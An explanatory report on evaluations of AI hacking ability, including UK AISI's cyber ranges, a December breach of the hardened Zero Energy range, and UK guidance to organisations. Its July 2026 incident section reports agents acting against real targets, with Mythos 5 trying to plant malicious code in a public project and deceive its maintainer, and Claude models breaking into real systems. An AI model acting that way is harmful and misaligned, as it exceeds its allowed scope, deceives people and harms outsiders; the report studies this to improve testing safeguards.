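AI agents can also defend networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the attacker captured every flag with no defender and none against the best defensive set-up. On a more complex company network, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and limited it to taking over 45% fewer machines, but did not stop it.

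Detecting an attacker is only useful if the defender responds well. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker on that company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model had failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out.

This experiment is better evidence that defenders make a difference than of how large the difference is. The defenders could fix weaknesses as well as look for intruders, so the attacker sometimes failed because the network had become harder to break into. The attacker also had only an hour on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks. Most of the researchers worked for two security firms, one of which sells simulated networks.

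### What could make the results too low

Other features of AISI's tests made them harder for the model. The token limit probably lowered the early checkpoint's scores, though not the newer one's, and the simple scaffold probably lowered the scores of both.

AISI also let the model work alone. A skilled attacker could step in when it got stuck, and with a hint, some of the seven failed attempts in April might have succeeded. AISI has not measured how much the models it tests would help a human attacker.

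The model also had no reason to avoid detection, so its behaviour on an undefended range is a poor guide to how well it would hide if an attacker told it to. Later results suggest that stealth may be a relative weakness of AI models, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that OpenAI model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 22 short tasks. Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol. Its success rate at evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed, was 52%, up from 51%. Because there were so few tasks, this is only weak evidence that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills.

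These errors matter for different targets, so they do not simply cancel out. AISI's figures are probably too low for a skilled, well-funded attacker who uses the model against a neglected network, and probably too high for a model working alone against a network with an alert security team.

### Why undefended tests are running out of room

AISI predicted in its April report that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint protection and people or software responding to attacks in real time.

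RAND, a US research organisation, came to a similar view in June. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking puzzles they had earlier given to human volunteers. The volunteers had up to eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots, but almost never solved the harder puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Code, running publicly available models, solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real hacking knowledge.

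Sperisen and colleagues concluded that puzzles may be close to saturation and that undefended ranges may soon follow. Their own experiment supports only the claim about puzzles. For ranges, they relied on AISI's April report, so their agreement with AISI is not independent evidence. AISI's May results made the prediction about ranges look more likely, since the newer checkpoint completed both ranges.

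RAND recommends tests with active defenders, but warns that these are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats a weak security team may fail against a strong one, as the CISA exercise suggests. An AI defender is cheaper and easier to reuse than a human team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that it also keeps a test from becoming too easy, because attackers and defenders improve together. But if testers keep upgrading the defender, models' scores from different years are no longer comparable.

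### Zero Energy

AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

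Zorz describes the range as three separate Windows environments for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection runs automatically. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details for the Windows environments. AISI asked them to gain administrative control of the research systems and told them nothing else.

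The biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a way in. A failure might therefore only mean that the network is secure, whereas a model that fails on a range with a planted route has missed something that was there. A success is more impressive, because the model has found a weakness that the designers did not intend.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
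| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than six in ten. By the Wilson method, they are compatible with a true success rate of 76% or more. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it excludes unfinished runs.

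GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which is within the limit AISI set for Mythos Preview in April. The run cost $168, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for one takeover of The Last Ones by the newer checkpoint. It cost less partly because OpenAI charges less per token, but an attacker benefits from the lower cost whatever the reason.

The models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the network's protections worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters because endpoint protection is best at stopping tools it already recognises.

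AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, not for Mythos Preview, and expects to test other companies' models later. The December results show how far the best AI models had come by the end of 2026, but they don't show how Mythos Preview would have done on the same network in April.

### How well protected was Zero Energy?

Zero Energy was hardened, meaning that it had few weaknesses, but it had no SOC, and no person or AI responded to the attack. This could matter a great deal in a 15-hour run. In the CISA exercise, the water company's staff needed at most 20 minutes to isolate a machine, so a similar team would have had many chances to intervene. But it would first have had to notice the attack, and AISI's test cannot show whether it would have.

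An error in the router's settings also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had meant them to break into the network's outer machines first, so the results are not a fair test of the network as designed. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the error alone was not enough for a model to succeed. Real administrators make mistakes like this too, and five months of work by specialists did not prevent this one.

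The test network lacked some ordinary protections. AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both gaps probably made the attack easier. The objective was also narrow, since the models had to take control of the research systems but did not have to, for example, steal large amounts of data unnoticed.

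The effects of other differences from a real company are harder to judge. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on its own computers, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. It had no real employees, who might notice an attack but might also fall for a trick, and whose normal activity might hide an attacker. It also had none of the forgotten old systems that build up in real networks and often give attackers an easier way in, so many companies are probably less secure than Zero Energy in some respects, even if they have a security team.

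AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not describe the public versions.

### Irregular's results on hardened targets

Irregular got more mixed results when it tested GPT-6 Astra, the slower of the two successful models. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

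| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide, but neither model solved any elite challenges. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

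That result can be reconciled with Zero Energy, where the same model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, if it was good at finding gaps in a well-built network but could not yet break the best-protected individual systems. A network gives an attacker more to work with than a single product does. It has many machines, accounts and settings, and one mistake in how they fit together may be enough to let the attacker in. AISI's network contained such a mistake and was missing some updates. A hardened product can also resist attack while the network around it does not.

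This distinction also affects OpenAI's danger rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this level. Zero Energy is mainly evidence for the second condition, while Irregular's results count against GPT-6 Astra meeting the first. How strong the support is depends on whether a network with a misconfigured router and no security team counts as a hardened target.

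### The July 2026 incident

More realistic tests can also endanger outsiders. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it usually did, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study for AISI, found that the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated.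 In simulated reruns, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming them, it promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and a review of its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most of its testing. The November runs on Zero Energy came after these changes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The timing alone does not show that Anthropic bypassed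 the institute because of the pause.

### The cost of realism

AISI previously allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests still need controlled access to resemble real attacks. A model without the internet may also score lower than it would if a real attacker were using it. Limited access, for example to a list of approved sites, would reduce the danger while keeping some realism.

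Access can also be accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the internet. Testers therefore need barriers that work even when the instructions are wrong or the model ignores them.

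Monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is meant to involve a lot of suspicious behaviour. Irregular found that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the attacks a model is allowed to make. In the incidents it investigated, models had gone outside the test in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. In AISI's case, this happened in about one run in 12, but staff first learned of it from general security monitoring, not from monitoring of the test itself.

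Agents that can reach the internet may also distort the scores. In the July test, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Sperisen and colleagues similarly saw one AI model take advantage of progress that a different model had made. A later model can then look more capable than it is. Testers can prevent this by wiping every machine between runs, but not when the material is on the public internet. AISI said after the incident that it was checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

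## What did AISI tell organisations to do, and is it enough?

In April 2026 AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. This is sound advice for most organisations, since the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw that autumn exploited familiar weaknesses. It is not enough for organisations that a determined attacker would single out or that depend on old systems. In December the NCSC asked for updates within hours, fewer systems on the internet and rehearsed recovery plans.

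### The April advice

AISI's April report ends with a few sentences of advice. AISI urged organisations to attend to "cybersecurity basics" because Mythos Preview could attack weakly protected systems and AISI thought other companies would probably develop similar models. It named the four measures, none specific to AI, and pointed readers to Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme run by the NCSC.

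AISI inferred this advice from its results and did not test it. The model took over The Last Ones by exploiting common weaknesses, so removing such weaknesses should make an attack harder. Running the model on a copy of the network with the updates installed and the passwords changed would have shown how much harder, but AISI has not reported doing this.

### How the four measures interrupt an attack

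A joinery firm with 40 staff, for example, might have an office PC for each employee, a remote-access server for those who work from home, and an accounts server that holds customers' bank details. To steal those details, an attacker would have to get in, obtain a useful password, move from machine to machine and copy the data out.

**Security updates** mainly help prevent the break-in. Suppose the maker of the remote-access software publishes a fix for a serious flaw. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, and Mythos Preview was especially good at turning known flaws into working attacks. If the firm installs the fix that night, it removes the flaw before most attackers can exploit it. But updates don't stop someone who has a stolen password or knows of a flaw the software's maker hasn't discovered.

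**Access controls** limit who can log in and what each account can do, which makes passwords harder to steal and use. A salesperson's stolen password is much less useful if the firm also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Even if an attacker gets onto the salesperson's PC, the salesperson's login should not open the accounts server. If the same administrator password works on all 40 PCs, an attacker who steals it can get into every one of them.

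**Secure configuration** means changing unsafe default settings and switching off whatever the firm does not need. This makes it harder for an attacker to find targets and move between machines. For example, the firm can block the sales PCs from connecting directly to the accounts server, since they have no reason to do so. It can also delete old test accounts and passwords saved in files.

**Logging** records events such as logins and large data transfers. It doesn't block attacks, but it lets someone notice one under way or work out afterwards which machines the attacker reached. A firm of this size has nobody reading logs overnight, so it needs automatic alerts or an outside company to watch them.

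If each of the first three measures stopped half of the attempts that reached it, one attempt in eight would succeed. But AI agents can easily retry, and ten attempts, if independent, would give the attacker about a 74% chance of at least one success. Someone who saw the first failures in the logs could cut the attacker off long before the tenth attempt. These numbers are invented, but they show why logging belongs on the list even though it doesn't block attempts itself.

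### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. At the standard level, an organisation answers questions about its own systems and an assessor marks the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent technical audit. Certificates last 12 months. A small firm can start with a free readiness tool and a free half-hour call with an approved adviser, according to *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* (2026).

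These controls cover three of AISI's four measures but not logging, so a company could earn the certificate AISI points to and still have no record of an attack.

Few organisations hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme issued 37,298 standard certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, a combined 19% more than the year before. The UK has well over a million businesses with employees, so only a few per cent can have been certified. CyberSmart, a firm that sells help with certification, points out that the official figures are for certificates rather than organisations, and an organisation with Plus also holds the standard certificate.

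Computer Weekly reported a much higher figure from a government survey, in which 30% of businesses said they adhered to the scheme, up from 23% a year earlier. The survey left out small businesses, and saying you follow the scheme is easier than passing its assessment.

The most striking official evidence of the scheme's effect is a government figure, also reported by Computer Weekly, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference probably reflects who applies, since a company careful enough to seek a certificate may have had fewer incidents anyway, and the figure does not separate this from the effect of the controls. The claims also predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. The gap is large enough that the controls probably help, but it would be a mistake to expect certification to cut a careless company's claims by 92%.

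### What ministers and regulators added

Two days after AISI's report, Kendall and Jarvis cited its tests in their open letter and told businesses that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. But they asked for more than AISI had, saying that boards should discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, rehearse their response to a serious incident and build Cyber Essentials requirements into their supply chains. They also recommended Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to possible attacks, and mentioned free cyber insurance for small organisations that get certified.

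The ministers also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, a broader claim than AISI's estimate that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months.

Ofcom's Black also cited the evaluation, but directed operators of essential services to a more demanding standard, the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. Unlike Cyber Essentials, the framework covers detecting attacks and limiting their damage. Ofcom said it would contact operators to check their progress.

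In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury went further in a joint statement that did not mention AISI. They expected firms that had neglected the fundamentals to become "progressively more exposed". They wanted firms to fix more flaws, faster, with automation where appropriate, and to manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software. AISI's list does not mention suppliers. If the joinery firm's accounts software has a flaw, the firm can do little until the supplier fixes it.

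In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote that their recommended actions were "not new, but are now urgent". They also told leaders to assume that breaches would occur and to prepare to contain them. This is a significant addition to AISI's four measures, which are mostly about preventing or noticing breaches.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

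By then, keeping up with updates had become harder. AI was helping developers to find flaws, and each fix is another update to install. In May the NCSC had warned of a "patch wave" and advised organisations to turn on automatic updates and start with internet-facing systems, iTnews reported in *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. In early November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. He warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

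On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using automated tools built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such tool was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

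This is the best evidence so far for the April advice because it comes from real attacks, but it has two limits. First, "best practice" is a higher standard than AISI's four basics or a Cyber Essentials certificate, so the NCSC did not say that those alone would have been enough. Second, the agency can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. It said that current tools were noisy and easy to detect, but that future ones might be stealthier. Any attacks that already used quieter methods would be less likely to appear in its evidence.

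### The NCSC's stronger advice in December

The NCSC responded on 1 December to the breach of Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range with no planted way in. In its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency argued that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a report by the IT firm KBY Technologies, sets out three priorities from the post.

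The first is to reduce what the organisation exposes to the internet. It should disconnect any system that does not need to be online, and put many of the others behind a login service or a private network connection. The NCSC wants the systems still exposed to be updated "within hours (rather than days)" and monitored continuously for signs of a break-in. The organisation should also know how it would isolate and restore each system.

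The NCSC also advises organisations to replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside.

The third priority is the rest of the network. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, and multi-factor authentication where passkeys are not available. It also wants organisations to test their backups and practise responding to incidents.

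| Area | AISI, April | Cyber Essentials | NCSC, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Regular | Within 14 days for serious flaws | Within hours for systems on the internet |
| Logins | Robust access controls | Multi-factor authentication for cloud services | Passkeys where possible |
| Monitoring | Comprehensive logging | Not required | Continuous for systems on the internet |
| Unsupported software | Not mentioned | Remove or isolate | Remove |
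| Recovery | Not mentioned | Backups recommended | Tested backups and practice exercises |

The NCSC acknowledged that little of this advice was new. The biggest change is speed. A company could meet the Cyber Essentials deadline for updates and still leave a serious flaw open for 13 days longer than the NCSC now thinks wise. A stricter version of the scheme introduced automatic failures over security updates in April 2026, according to the security firm DigitalXRAID, but companies still have days to install them.

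Updating within hours leaves little time to check that an update works, and a faulty one could shut the joinery firm out of its own accounts. The firm would probably still be right to accept that risk for its remote-access server, which anyone on the internet can attack. It has more reason to wait a day or two before updating a machine that only its own staff can reach.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

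In April, AISI called AI hacking skills "dual use" and said they could greatly improve defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an earlier article by AISI and the NCSC described three defensive uses: finding weaknesses before attackers do, sorting through alerts and logs, and automatically taking actions such as blocking traffic or revoking a user's access.

AISI later tried the first of these on itself. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy contained no real data, but its flaws also applied to the real platform. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

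The staff tried three methods. A coding agent read the source code and reported possible flaws, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action. The second and third methods both found a mistake in how the system kept users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other users' work. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the mistake. They fixed it, along with several other faults.

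Those costs leave out the staff's time, which was the scarcer resource. Reading the source code was the easiest method to set up but took the most human effort, because many of the model's findings were exaggerated and experienced engineers had to sort them. The joinery firm has no such engineers, so it could buy the same search for a few hundred pounds and be unable to tell which of the reported flaws mattered.

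The exercise also exposed a weakness in the advice on logging. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system picked up some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. A company will miss an attack if its alerting software does not recognise it, even if the NCSC is right that current AI attacks are noisy.

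In September, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and can usually try again when one fails. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on systems that people need. An update or firewall rule that goes wrong can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

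AISI's experiment does not contradict this. Looking for flaws is an attacker's task done for the defender's benefit, and it gives the same clear signal, because the agent either reaches the forbidden data or does not. The agent also worked on a copy, where its mistakes could not hurt anyone. Reading the source code, the method that never tried an attack, produced the most false alarms. People, not the models, decided what to fix. AI has proved useful to defenders for finding flaws, while Chismon's doubts are mostly about letting it act on what it finds.

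Others in government are more hopeful. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that models were finding flaws "before the adversary does", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. In April, according to a UK Government announcement, Jarvis asked AI companies to help build systems that would find and address weaknesses in critical networks by themselves. The NCSC is developing such a capability, called Cyber Shield. Chismon supports the research but considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and advises organisations not to wait for it. They can start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for a human analyst.

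Chismon's argument is the stronger one for the near term. He predicted that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow, and two months later the NCSC reported that they had. This doesn't prove that attackers have gained more than defenders overall, since nobody can count the attacks prevented because a defender's model found the flaw first. The balance also differs between organisations, because finding more flaws helps those that can check and repair them quickly but does little for those that take months to install an update.

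### Which organisations does the April advice protect?

The advice best suits organisations like the joinery firm. Most criminals have no particular reason to attack it, and will often move on if the easy ways in are closed. The NCSC's December assessment supports this view. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC also warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

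A power company or a laboratory with valuable research needs more than basic defences. An attacker who wants that target can keep paying for attempts, and Zero Energy was breached despite following many good practices. Such an organisation needs people who can respond within minutes, and should plan for an intruder who gets past the basic defences.

The advice to update regularly is also hard to follow for organisations with equipment that no longer receives updates, as many hospitals and factories have. A hospital can keep an outdated scanner off the internet and isolated from its other machines, but eventually it has to pay for a new one. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

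Organisations have limited time to make these changes. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Attackers can run such models on their own computers, where no company can block misuse or withdraw access. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, as AISI's work suggests, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra as early as spring. The joinery firm could turn on automatic updates and multi-factor authentication this week, but replacing a hospital's old equipment is likely to take much longer.
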